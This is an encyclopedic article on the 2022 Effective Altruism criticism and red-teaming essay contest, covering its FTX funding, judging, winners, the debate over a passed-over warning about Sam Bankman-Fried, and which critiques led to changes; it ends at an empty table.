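# The Effective Altruism Criticism Contest after the collapse of FTX

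## The contest, its FTX funding and the collapse

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was a 2022 writing competition that offered cash prizes for criticism of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement has its own charities, funders and discussion site, the EA Forum. Its members work on causes including malaria, factory farming and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Red teaming means deliberately looking for the strongest case against a plan or belief, regardless of one's own view.

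The prize money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt about six weeks after the contest's results came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known donors and had promised to give away his fortune. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. In February 2022 his FTX Foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). By 1 September 2022 it had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. Of that, $13.9 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum and gave the contest operational support.

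### The rules

Three people organised the contest: Lizka Vaintrob, the content specialist at CEA; Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Joshua Teperowski Monrad, who worked on biosecurity at the donor advisory group Effective Giving. They proposed it on 25 March in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) and asked readers for suggestions. They opened the contest on 1 June with *Announcing a contest* (2022), which set a deadline of 1 September and accepted anything written since the March post.

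Their reasoning was partly economic. A company that makes a bad product eventually runs out of money, but a charity can keep raising funds even if its work does no good, so someone has to create feedback deliberately. They also thought good criticism was scarce because the work, such as checking another person's footnotes, is slow and brings little reward. And they worried that as the movement grew, newcomers would defer to the views of senior people and funders.

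Judges were to ask how far an entry had caused them to "change my mind about something important". A large shift in confidence counted, even if the judge ended up on the same side as before. Vaintrob and colleagues then listed seven qualities they expected good entries to have, while saying that no entry needed all of them:

- critical: it questions some part of EA theory or practice, though it may conclude that the original was right
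- important: the issue affects how much good the movement can do
- constructive and action-relevant: where possible it recommends a specific, realistic change
- transparent and legible: the author states their expertise, confidence and methods, and the argument is easy to argue with
- aware: it deals with existing replies
- novel: it offers new arguments, or puts familiar ones in a new way
- focused: it takes on a small number of claims, texts or decisions

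The contest was open to people outside the movement. Entrants could write anonymously or submit privately through a form, and anyone who referred a winning piece by someone else could earn 5% of its prize. The standard prizes were $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. The organisers said they might also award $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement, but they never did.

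Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned entrants against criticising a specific individual's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking that person first. They wanted entrants to focus on ideas and what people produce, because they thought speculation about character rarely helps. Anyone could take a complaint about a person or organisation to CEA's Community Health Team if the complaint was unsuitable for publication. This guidance, which came to matter a good deal later, was advice and not a rule, and at least one entrant did write about Bankman-Fried and the movement's conflicts of interest.

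### The panel

The panel at launch had thirteen members, including the three organisers. According to the affiliations in the launch post, ten of them worked for or sat on the board of an organisation in or close to the movement. The other three were a law student who had worked at a Washington think tank, the founder of a research consultancy and an independent blogger who wrote as Applied Divinity Studies. Four of the ten had ties to CEA: a member of its groups team, the head of its Community Health Team, a board member and Vaintrob. Another was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025).

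The judges were insiders, but their views varied. One described themselves as a left-leaning non-consequentialist, which is a minority position in EA. As safeguards, judges recused themselves when an entry criticised their own employer, and at least two people had to read each piece. The organisers also didn't let any single judge veto a winner, because a prize that requires everyone's approval tends to go to work that nobody objects to.

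There is a reasonable case for using insiders as judges. If the test of a criticism is whether it changes minds in the movement, insiders are the people whose minds have to change, and they know which arguments are old. The obvious drawback is that the judges' sense of what was important came from the same movement as the views being criticized. The contest had no panel of people strongly opposed to EA. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who won one of the prizes, suggested adding one as a second panel and thought it might well reach different conclusions.

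### The results

The contest drew 341 submissions, 105 of them through the submission form. The organisers disqualified about 45, mostly because they predated the March cutoff. About 60 became finalists, and 31 won prizes totalling $120,000.

Panellists cast nearly 800 votes, only a little over two per entry. Every submission got at least two votes and every top or second prize winner got at least four, but some of the $1,000 winners had only two. One member of the original panel stepped down and two people joined. Two judges, Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai, cast more than a quarter of all the votes. The panel never resolved some disagreements about who should win, so a prize meant that an entry had strong advocates on the panel, but not necessarily that the panel agreed with it. With so few readers per entry, a loss is weak evidence that a piece was bad.

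The top prizes went to:

- Alex Bates, $25,000 for two related pieces: a rebuild and critique of the cost-effectiveness model of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and a guide to handling uncertainty in such models
- Jennifer Lin, $20,000 for a review of the Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive **(AI)**
- Lukas Gloor, $20,000 for a framework for population ethics, the study of how to weigh the interests of people who may or may not come to exist

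The runners-up got $5,000 each:

- Haydn Belfield, on how well-meaning scientists talked themselves into an arms race over nuclear weapons, and how AI researchers might do the same **(AI)**
- Toby Crisford, against "anthropic shadow", the idea that observers underestimate catastrophes because they can only look back from worlds that survived
- an anonymous author, on weaknesses in the work of Animal Charity Evaluators
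- another anonymous author, on CEA's record in building the EA community
- Nuño Sempere, on $200 million of Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform
- Tyler Alterman, on his own slide into, and out of, an all-consuming version of EA
- Michael Nielsen, on the movement as a whole, including its habit of absorbing every criticism as a way to do EA better

Two of the ten prizes at these levels went to entries about AI. Three runners-up and Bates's entry on GiveWell criticised named organisations, including CEA, which was helping to run the contest. Despite the panel's ties to CEA, a long list of CEA's failings won a prize.

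The other twenty winners got $1,000 each. One was a private submission by Sempere. The organisers encouraged Sempere to publish it if the organisation concerned had not dealt with its main claims within a year. Another, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attacked the contest itself. All the judges had a conflict of interest over Mowshowitz's entry, so the usual recusal rule could not solve the problem.

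### The money

Vaintrob and colleagues disclosed from the start that the prize money would come through the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program, which authorised outside agents to make grants on their own initiative, with only light oversight from FTX. They added that the EA Forum was neither sponsoring the prize nor liable for it.

The fund's public list of grants included $100,000 for the contest's prize money, well under a thousandth of what the fund had awarded by September. Through another regrant, the fund gave one researcher $46,000 for six months of work on criticism of the movement.

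The panel awarded $120,000, which is $20,000 more than the listed grant. The organisers had said that they might exceed the original sum if the entries were good enough, but there is no public explanation of where the difference came from. The judges were also so impressed by a comment on one of the winning posts that they gave its author an extra $1,000, which came from the Forum team's own budget.

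### The collapse

The organisers had promised results by the end of September. The EA Forum's index page for the entries, *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022), gives the results post a timestamp of 1:50 AM on 1 October 2022, with no time zone. If that is Universal Time, it was still the evening of 30 September in North America. The safest date to use is 1 October.

The first widely noticed report of trouble at FTX came a month later, on 2 November, when the news site CoinDesk wrote that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token FTX had issued. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its holdings of the token. Customers rushed to take their money out, and on 8 November FTX stopped processing withdrawals. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 41 days after the results.

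The Future Fund's staff left at the same time. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected many committed grants to go unpaid. In the post, timestamped 02:04 on 11 November, they wrote that they had resigned "earlier today", so in American time zones the resignation may have happened on the 10th. ABI dates both the bankruptcy and the announcement of the resignation to the 11th.

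The contest had closed and the panel had named its winners before the first reports of trouble at FTX appeared, so the collapse could at most have prevented a second round. In a later forum thread, *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a user asked whether there would be more such prizes, under the mistaken impression that the contest had been "shut down" because FTX funded it.

### What happened to the prizes

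It is unclear whether every winner was paid. The organisers said they would contact winners about collecting their prizes, and asked anyone who had heard nothing by 8 October to write to them. The bankruptcy came almost five weeks after that date, which was enough time to pay 31 prizes, though such payments are often late. The organisers do not seem to have confirmed publicly that they paid every prize, and no winner seems to have complained publicly about not being paid.

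A different FTX contest, easily confused with this one, very probably did fail to pay its prizes. The Future Fund had offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its assumptions about the future of AI. That contest was still running when FTX collapsed. Beckstead, the fund's former head, later added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

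Winners who did get their money also had to worry about having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who manage what is left of it (the estate) can try to recover payments it made beforehand, including gifts. These recoveries, known as clawbacks, are easiest for payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case from 13 August 2022 onwards. If FTX paid the winners directly in October, those payments fell within that period. If FTX had given the $100,000 to an intermediary earlier in the summer, the intermediary was the estate's more natural target.

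CEA is the most likely candidate for that role, since it handled the contest's operations and winners were to write to a CEA address about their prizes. CEA was then part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities. Both charities settled with the estate, for a total of $26,786,503, which equalled everything they had received from FTX in 2022 (Effective Ventures, *EV updates*). The American charity accounted for more than $22.5 million of this (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). If the contest's money passed through either charity, the estate has already recovered an equal sum and the winners had little to fear. But Effective Ventures did not itemise the total, so this remains a guess.

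Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024. According to the examiner, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, began with the largest, and concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it brought in. Most of the contest's prizes were $1,000 and the biggest was $25,000, so they seem like the kind of payment the estate would leave alone. However, Open Philanthropy's lawyers did not know where the cutoff was, and they knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. There is no public sign that any of those letters concerned a contest prize.

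The best-documented case of a winner giving up FTX money involves two earlier grants rather than a contest prize. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who won $1,000 for a piece on vegan nutrition in the movement, had also received two FTX grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022, before the contest had any winners. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, she explained that about a fifth of the grant money was unspent when FTX failed, and that she did not think it was hers to keep. Although the legal deadline for clawbacks passed in November 2024, she tried for months to return the remainder to the FTX estate. She got no reply and planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, if the estate still did not respond. She did not mention the contest prize, and no other winner appears to have said publicly what they did with theirs.

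## The warning about Bankman-Fried and the charge of shallow criticism

After FTX collapsed, critics of the contest often cited an entry that had won nothing. Someone using the pseudonym Sven Rone published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* on Medium on 31 August 2022, the day before the deadline. It was about the movement's dependence on very rich donors, with Bankman-Fried as the main example.

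Rone argued that a movement that depends on a donor's money has a reason to adopt moral and political views that suit the donor. EA gained funds and prestige as the cryptocurrency industry grew, so its members had an incentive to think well of the industry, defend Bankman-Fried against outsiders and play down criticism from inside. Some of this might be unconscious self-censorship. Rone's main evidence was the coverage by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Its profile described his donations at length as a reason to admire him, and never as a possible conflict of interest. Rone added that if Bankman-Fried were involved in an ethical or legal scandal, the movement "would inevitably be damaged as well".

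Rone wanted the movement to publish its conflicts of interest and then work out how to limit them. As far as Rone could tell, EA's only existing safeguards were debate on its own forums and invitations to criticise it, such as this contest, and Rone thought these were nowhere near enough. The entry closed by disclosing that Rone had no affiliation with the movement and had felt some temptation to soften the argument for a jury made up mostly of its members.

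One panelist did praise the entry in a comment under the results, listing it among submissions that deserved attention or had come close to an award. The panelist was unsure about including it and disagreed with some of its specific claims, but thought that relying on a few funders was an important risk, "plausibly relevant outside of the specific case of SBF / crypto".

In the same thread, the forum user Stuart Buck wrote that it would have been interesting to see an entry about how little interest EA had shown in the ethics of Bankman-Fried's wealth. Buck asked whether any of that wealth came from fees on scams, Ponzi schemes and money laundering, and offered to apologise if there was a good explanation. Somebody replied with a link to Rone's entry.

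After the collapse, Buck said that a second, harsher comment "got downvoted a lot" and that Buck had deleted it "out of a bit of cowardice". Buck then reposted the text. In it, Buck pointed out that FTX had sold an early stake to Binance, an exchange that Reuters had linked to billions of dollars in criminal funds. Buck also complained that FTX had appointed a lawyer with ties to an online poker cheating scandal as its compliance chief, and that it was buying a crypto lender that had agreed to pay $100 million in penalties. Buck still thought the comment was right when deleting it, and nobody had shown that it was wrong. Other users disputed that it had been heavily downvoted. One of them, who could still see the deleted comment, thought it had probably received only one or two downvotes.

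Rone's entry appeared on the EA Forum itself only after FTX failed, when a user who had found it after a long search urged others to repost it. The user also noted that "it didn't forecast FTX fraud". This matters because people have used the entry to support three separate accusations: that the contest failed to predict the fraud, that it undervalued a warning about depending on one donor, and that FTX's money biased the judges.

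### Did the contest fail to predict the fraud?

No known contest entry predicted the collapse of FTX. It is harder to say whether anyone should have expected a writing contest to predict it.

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known version of the complaint, though he aimed it at the FTX Future Fund rather than the contest. In *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he observed that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, despite being as close to it as possible. This made him sceptical that they could predict existential risks in general, which involve more complex and more distant systems. He thought many of the real dangers came down to hubris and human frailty, and preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions.

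One forum user replied that the Future Fund had run an open competition for project ideas, and that anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed an investigation into Bankman-Fried's businesses. As far as this user knew, nobody had. Others doubted that missing a fraud by one's own donor is much evidence of how well one can assess, for example, a pandemic. Judging engineered viruses hardly depends on skill at reading a balance sheet, so Cowen's inference seems weak as a claim about forecasting skill, though it is stronger as a claim about what the fund's staff were paying attention to.

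Jeff Kaufman, a forum writer whose own pay may have come partly from an FTX grant, didn't think the fraud had been obvious. He argued that the red flags people cited (large profits, young founders, an office in the Bahamas, the crypto business itself) were cause for scrutiny but not strong signs of fraud. FTX had raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. But Kaufman also rejected the excuse that nobody could expect EA to catch what Sequoia had missed. A venture fund makes many risky bets and can afford to lose one, whereas FTX was probably EA's second-largest source of money, and the movement had also staked its reputation on Bankman-Fried. EA therefore had more reason than the investors to investigate, and could have hired professionals to do it. Kaufman wasn't sure that more vetting would have exposed the misuse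 of customer funds.

Commenters added evidence on both sides. FTX employees had put their savings into the company and evidently did not see the fraud coming. But some people in EA had known Bankman-Fried for years, and may have had information that investors lacked about the departure of many staff from Alameda in 2018.

An essay contest is a poor way to uncover that sort of information, so the accusation that this one should have predicted the fraud mostly fails. Entrants had no access to FTX's accounts, and Vaintrob and colleagues had advised against questioning individuals' motives, which would have discouraged someone with a damaging story about Bankman-Fried. Even Buck's deleted comment, the most pointed warning, was about FTX's business partners, not about FTX taking its customers' deposits.

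### Did the judges undervalue the warning?

People could see that the movement depended heavily on one donor without predicting a fraud. EA groups could have taken legal advice and planned for losing FTX's money for any reason. A commenter on Kaufman's post compared such precautions to wearing a seatbelt, which people do without expecting a crash on that trip.

The panel did award $1,000 to one entry on a closely related subject, *Ways money can make things worse*, which the researcher Jan Kulveit wrote mainly for people who decide how to spend large sums. Kulveit argued that the prospect of funding changes what people believe as well as what they say. In one of his invented examples, a student who is paid well to build an EA group has doubts about the movement. She feels that voicing them too loudly could hurt her next grant and that dwelling on them is unproductive. He also described how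 money could draw researchers towards a funder's favourite topics and turn friendships into networking. To get readers to weigh money against trust, he asked them to imagine a button that would add billions of dollars to EA's funds but delete a random 10% of its high-trust relationships.

A commenter on the post applied the point to the Future Fund, which seemed to them to have already "swayed the ideological center" of the movement. As an example, they said people in EA had begun to spend a lot of time on politics after a $12 million donation, though no one had made a new argument that it was worthwhile.

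The judges mainly criticised Kulveit's entry for relying on invented examples and not showing how likely the problems were in practice. Rone had supplied a real example, naming the donor and the organisation, and won nothing. Kulveit also had much closer ties to the panel. He credited some of his ideas to Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the judges. It is not public whether Cotton-Barratt voted on the piece.

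There were reasonable grounds for marking Rone's entry down. It showed that 80,000 Hours had an incentive to flatter Bankman-Fried, but it did not identify a decision that would have gone differently without his money. Rone thought this hardly mattered, because the movement should manage such incentives whether or not they have had an effect. The entry's recommendations were also quite general. Still, the organisers had asked for work on things that "really matter", and the loss of this donor turned out to matter more than nearly anything the prize-winners discussed. The panel probably should have given the entry at least a $1,000 prize, of which there were twenty, though this is unlikely to have protected anyone so soon before the bankruptcy.

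### Did FTX's money bias the judging?

FTX funded both the prizes and CEA, which created a conflict of interest. The recusal rule covered judges whose own organisation was criticised, but the launch post did not discuss entries that criticised the contest's funder. The organisers later acknowledged a conflict over Mowshowitz's entry, but not over Rone's.

There is almost no evidence that the conflict of interest changed a result. About nine in ten eligible entries won nothing, so Rone's loss needs no special explanation. Other entries that panelists admired also lost. "Bad Omens in Current Community Building", a critique of how EA groups recruit students, fell just below the prize threshold, although one judge said it had changed their mind more than any other post on the subject. Kulveit won with a piece about the harm large sums of money can do. A panelist also publicly recommended Rone's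 entry while FTX was still funding the movement, which would be unlikely if the panel were trying to protect its funder.

After the collapse, one forum user claimed without evidence that the panel had denied Rone a prize because of the public relations risk. The panel's scores for the entry aren't public. Subtler bias remains possible, including the unconscious kind that both Rone and Kulveit described, but the case for it rests on the judges' incentives, not on anything they are known to have done.

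### "Doing EA Better"

*Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, made the broadest use of Rone's entry. About ten members of the movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted it anonymously in January 2023. They had begun discussing it in the summer of 2022 and had written most of it by the time FTX crashed, so it was not simply a reaction to the scandal, although they quoted Cowen and thought the crash had strengthened their case. They also proposed a long list of reforms.

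They explained what happened to Rone by saying that EA welcomes shallow critiques and resists deep ones. They informally defined a shallow critique as one that adjusts something within a structure everyone already accepts, such as "We should rate intervention X 12% higher than we currently do." Such a critique tends to use the movement's jargon and doesn't criticise capitalism. A deep critique suggests that a fundamental belief or practice is wrong, which implies that people may have wasted years on it. It may also criticise prominent figures, sound as if an outsider wrote it, or reflect politics other than the liberal, technocratic kind common in EA.

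They thought money was the main deterrent to criticism, because a few closely connected funders paid for most work in the field and people who wanted another grant kept quiet. They cited Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors after writing *Democratising Risk*, a paper critical of how EA approaches existential risk.

The definition combines several things that can vary independently: how fundamental the claim is, whom it targets, its tone and its politics. Rone's entry was deep because it criticized the movement's star donor and treated cryptocurrency as a political project. But it asked for disclosure and management of conflicts of interest, which are routine at many charities. *Doing EA Better* also overstated how strongly the entry showed fear inside the movement. It said that Rone used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, but Rone's own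 disclaimer mentioned only reputational damage, and Rone was not a member of the movement.

### Mowshowitz's critique and the prize list

Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar charge while the contest was still open. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), he began by praising the prize money and the contest's existence. He then listed 21 assumptions that he thought EA took for granted, among them utilitarianism, quantification, distributing money through grant applications, and the idea that recruiting people to EA is good. He strongly disagreed with 13 of them. He complained that the announcement invited criticism of EA's tactics, and to a degree its strategy, but signalled that entrants should not question the assumptions.

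He based this on a close reading of the judging criteria. He thought the organisers' central question, how far an entry had changed the judge's mind, was excellent. But he thought they should have judged on that alone and offered the seven desirable qualities only as advice. He expected judges to take off marks for every missing quality. He worried most about the preference for constructive work, because telling people not to raise a problem without a solution is a common way to avoid hearing about problems. He admitted that the literal text often didn't support his reading, and he did not think the organisers had intended it.

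The judges' published remarks support him on this point. They thought Michael Nielsen's essay was weaker for not offering an alternative to EA, found many of Tyler Alterman's recommendations vague, and faulted Mowshowitz for a lack of concrete recommendations. One panelist speculated that the more an entry attacked EA's foundations, the less likely it was to contain clear recommendations, because doing both is so much work. If that is right, a preference for recommendations puts deep critiques at a disadvantage even when no judge is hostile to them.

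All three won prizes anyway. Nielsen's essay contained the phrase that caught on best with the judges, "EA judo", and several panelists said they had used it repeatedly since reading the essay. In judo, a fighter uses the opponent's force against them. In EA judo, a critic shows that something EA does is ineffective or harmful, and an effective altruist replies that finding this out is what EA is for, so the criticism strengthens the case for EA. Effective altruists can answer nearly any criticism of what the movement does this way without reconsidering the idea of EA.

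How many such critiques won depends on who is counting. In April 2025 Maxim Vandaele shared on the EA Forum an essay by Bob Jacobs, a former participant in the movement, called *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*. Jacobs objected to EA's reliance on large donors, its treatment of dissent and the concentration of influence within it. A commenter there went through the summaries of the 31 winners, looking for criticism that a sceptical outsider might make or that might lead a member to think less of EA. The commenter found four:

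- Nielsen's essay ($5,000)
- Alterman's essay ($5,000)
- Abraham Rowe's list of critiques of EA that he wanted to read ($1,000)
- a post about how to handle disillusionment with EA ($1,000)

Together these four entries received $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. The commenter left out Mowshowitz because his target was the contest, which seems strict given his 21 assumptions. Lukas Gloor's entry on population ethics, which won $20,000, is also borderline. It reads like technical philosophy, but one judge thought it got to the heart of why utilitarian versions of EA can lead to absurd conclusions. Adding those two brings the total to six entries and $33,000, more than a quarter of the money. The contest therefore did not shut out deep critiques, though most of the prizes went to other kinds of work.

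These counts don't show whether the judges discriminated against deep critiques, because nobody has published how many of the 341 submissions were deep critiques. There may not have been many. The judge who held minority political views in EA said that the contest most lacked well-informed criticism from the left, and that EA's most vocal online critics had stayed away. The same judge basically agreed with Mowshowitz, and thought that an entry on demographics and power in EA, which won nothing, deserved at least $5,000. Another person commented under the results that they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique but found the task overwhelming and, with Mowshowitz's essay in mind, doubted that it would be welcome.

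A judge who read 170 entries gave a different explanation in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. The judge said that fundamental criticism rarely changes a reader's mind immediately. It makes them notice a problem slightly more often, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten the essay that started it. The contest asked judges to report changes of mind within a month of the deadline, which is too soon to detect such a slow effect. The judge conceded that "the weakness of the judges" was also part of the reason, and said that the best criticism was never submitted because it would have been unseemly for its author to win.

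Mowshowitz later called his own essay, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, "largely a failed experiment" that had not changed minds, though he conceded that winning a lesser prize had in a sense proved its point. A reader disagreed, saying the essay had aged very well because the top prizes had gone to incremental suggestions and the judges had passed over Rone.

### Replies to the charge

When *Doing EA Better* reposted its section on criticism, a commenter asked for at least one high-quality deep critique that EA had not properly considered. Another user pointed to Rone's piece. The first commenter replied that the piece would have had more impact if it had spent less time on conflicts of interest in general and said outright that crypto was bad.

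The group posting as ConcernedEAs took up the same issue in a ten-point reply to John Halstead, a researcher who had disputed much of their case. They argued that deep critiques were scarce because fear stopped people from publishing them, and offered *Democratising Risk* and their own post as two that had been published anyway. The argument is plausible, but it makes their claim hard to test, since it would be supported both by a shortage of deep critiques and by the publication of some that were badly received. Their own post is also an odd example of a critique that EA ignored, given how much detailed argument it provoked.

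Other commenters objected that openness is a virtue only towards good arguments. They said the authors had assumed that EA rejected anti-capitalist critiques out of closed-mindedness, when it might have rejected them for being wrong. Some also noticed that the authors seemed to want more openness to the left in particular. One doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund critics like the philosopher Alice Crary, who had called EA "a textbook case of moral corruption".

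The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had challenged this idea before the contest closed. In *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he discussed the claim that people in power prefer specific criticism to criticism of their whole paradigm because specific criticism is less challenging. He thought this was "the exact opposite of the truth". He explained in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* that he had expected someone to make that claim about EA, and that Mowshowitz then published something like it.

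Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote that others in his profession will happily agree that their field is systemically racist, because that accuses nobody in particular and requires little of them. They get defensive when asked why they prescribe one form of ketamine for depression and not another, because the question implies that they personally may be failing their patients. His EA example was Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants. A reader couldn't guess its conclusion in advance, it had an obvious practical implication, and identifiable people stood to lose status. Alexander thought the review had upset people, though their replies were polite. He didn't claim that criticism of a paradigm is always useless, but he thought that new paradigms come from an accumulation of specific failures, such as the small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury that counted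 against Newton's theory of gravity.

Rone's entry fits both theories. *Doing EA Better* classed it as deep because it criticised a powerful figure, and on Alexander's view it was threatening because it named one. Neither theory easily explains why Sempere won $5,000 for criticising the movement's largest funder while Rone won nothing for criticising its second-largest. One difference is that Sempere estimated how cost-effective the grants were, whereas Rone described an incentive without measuring its effects.

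## Whether the criticisms changed anything

When the contest's organisers announced the winners, they wrote that "criticisms are only useful if they lead to actual changes and improvements". They hoped people would correct specific errors, rethink their priorities and do more uncertainty analysis. In this section, "uptake" means a change in a belief, model, grant or rule that someone can trace to a criticism, so praise and long comment threads don't count.

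The organisers asked readers to tell them if an entry had changed their minds or actions but, with one exception, announced no plan to follow up. After FTX failed, a forum user asked whether it was anyone's job at the large EA organisations to read the entries and decide if something should change. A panelist in the same discussion thought that members had spotted many of the movement's problems but that "there isn't a good way of turning identified issues into constructive actions". A member could raise an issue but then had to trust the people in charge to deal with it.

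### GiveWell

The criticism that was most clearly taken up came from an entry that won only $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant re-examined GiveWell's estimate for deworming (treating children for parasitic worms). Most of the estimated benefit comes from treated children earning more as adults. GiveWell had assumed that this gain stays constant for decades, but the three critics thought it shrinks. In a hypothetical case, an extra $100 a year for 40 years adds up to $4,000, but if the gain shrinks by 5% a year, the total is only about $1,740.

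Alex Cohen, replying for GiveWell, agreed that allowing for more decay would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. GiveWell planned more research and expected the critique to change some of its funding recommendations. It wasn't sure the critics had the size of the decay right, since measurement problems could have exaggerated it.

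The $2–8 million is an estimate of how much the error had mattered, not of how much money GiveWell later moved. Still, even the low end is more than sixteen times what the contest paid in prizes. GiveWell also removed deworming charities from its top charities list in August 2022, soon after the critique appeared. But it attributed the change to a new rule requiring more confidence in a charity's impact, so the critique probably wasn't the cause.

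Alex Bates, who won $25,000, wanted GiveWell to add uncertainty analysis to its models, which mostly used a single best guess for each input. In an uncertainty analysis, the modeller gives each input a range, runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and checks how often the conclusion changes. Health economists do this routinely, and Bates rated its absence at GiveWell an "extremely severe" error. Some judges thought this rating was too strong, because it wasn't clear that any of GiveWell's recommendations would change.

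Miranda Kaplan of GiveWell told entrants that staff might not have time to publish full replies, and invited them to enter the same work in GiveWell's own Change Our Mind Contest, which closed on 31 October 2022. GiveWell has since moved some way towards what Bates wanted. Its reports on top charities now give a range for the most important inputs, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, next to the best guess. Bates asked for more, because varying one input at a time doesn't show how the uncertainties combine. Others pressed the same point. Sam Nolan won $1,000 in the criticism contest for an uncertainty analysis of one GiveWell estimate, and Noah Haber won a first prize in GiveWell's contest for an entry on the same weakness.

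Another forum user thought such contests might be worth $100,000 for collecting criticisms that a community "already knows how to accept but hasn't finished acting on yet". GiveWell fits that description well. It published its models, employed people to maintain them and had said it wanted corrections, so critics had somewhere to send improved versions.

### CEA, Open Philanthropy and the private entry

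Evidence that other criticisms were adopted is harder to find. The anonymous review of CEA's community building, which won $5,000, criticised CEA for understaffing, too few evaluations of its own projects and poor public communication. Max Dalton, who then ran CEA, acknowledged that holding important organisations to account was good for the movement. One panelist wanted similar reviews fairly regularly, so that people could tell whether CEA was repeating its mistakes. But many of the problems dated from an earlier period of turmoil, and the judges found the recommendations rather generic. No later change at CEA can be clearly traced to the review.

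Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants came too late to affect the biggest decision, which was to spin the programme off as a separate organisation, Just Impact, in late 2021. Sempere also suggested improvements to Open Philanthropy's general procedures, but there is no public sign that it made any of them because of the review.

The exception to the lack of follow-up was Sempere's other winning entry, which was private. The organisers had allowed a year for a response, which ended around 1 October 2023, but he does not seem to have published the piece or reported what the organisation did. In March 2024 he shared a series of critical posts from his blog in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (NunoSempere, 2024), but the private entry does not appear to be among them. The organisation may have fixed the problem, or Sempere may have let the matter drop.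 Outsiders can't tell, because the organisers never named the organisation.

### The nutrition tests

Elizabeth Van Nostrand's entry criticized EA for encouraging vegan diets without enough guidance on nutrition. The judges complained that she hadn't estimated the harm. She was already trying to do so with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She planned to test people in the movement for nutritional deficiencies, treat any she found and test them again.

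The testing was slow and expensive, at $613 for an initial test. By an early update, she had ordered five tests and received two results. Only one was from a vegan, which isn't enough to show how common deficiencies are among vegans. The vegan had planned their diet carefully and had healthy levels of every nutrient they supplemented, but was deficient in one they had missed.

The entry changed at least one judge's mind. Gavin Leech, who had been vegan for ten years, wrote that it had persuaded him that "we got the messaging wrong and plausibly did some harm". Van Nostrand was less satisfied with the movement as a whole, and in September 2023 she published a long essay accusing EA's vegan advocates of obstructing honest discussion of the health drawbacks of veganism.

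### The EA Bug Tracker

Leech, the judge who read 170 entries, noticed that most of them made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. He thought EA might be ignoring its critics, the critics might not be reading each other, or there might only be a small number of criticisms to make. He said that he and others were launching the EA Bug Tracker to find out which explanation was right and to keep valid criticisms in view, and he linked to a teaser. Programmers use bug trackers to list faults in software, and each fault stays on the list until someone fixes it or decides not to.

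The tracker probably never became a working tool. In September 2024 an EA Forum user posted *Consolidation of EA criticism?*, asking whether anyone had gathered the main critiques in one place. Sempere, who had won two prizes in the contest and would probably have known of a tracker, pointed the user to the forum's tag for criticism of the movement. The tag, which covered about 490 posts by April 2025, helps readers find criticisms but doesn't record whether anyone acted on them.

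### The reforms in *Doing EA Better*

*Doing EA Better*, published three and a half months after the contest results, suggested that future contests have clear routes for feeding red teams' findings into decisions within six months, and judges whose views differed from the EA mainstream. It also argued against citing a contest as proof that the movement was dealing with criticism. No EA organisation is known to have set up such a route for red teams' findings by the summer of 2023.

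The larger proposals in "Doing EA Better" were about power. The post argued that decision-making in EA was centralised, opaque and unaccountable. It cited research on collective intelligence as evidence that groups reason better when they are diverse and egalitarian, and argued that EA had tried to make individuals more rational but had neglected how the group worked. It called for the movement to make its funding decisions collectively within five years, and to disclose more about money and conflicts of interest.

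The day after their post appeared, Young (2023), in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, invited people to post reforms as separate comments so that others could vote on them. Some came from *Doing EA Better* and others were new. Young reasoned that a small core group governs EA, so anyone who wants change should give that group less to read and a clear sign of what the community thinks. These were some of the scores:

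| Proposal | Score |
|---|---|
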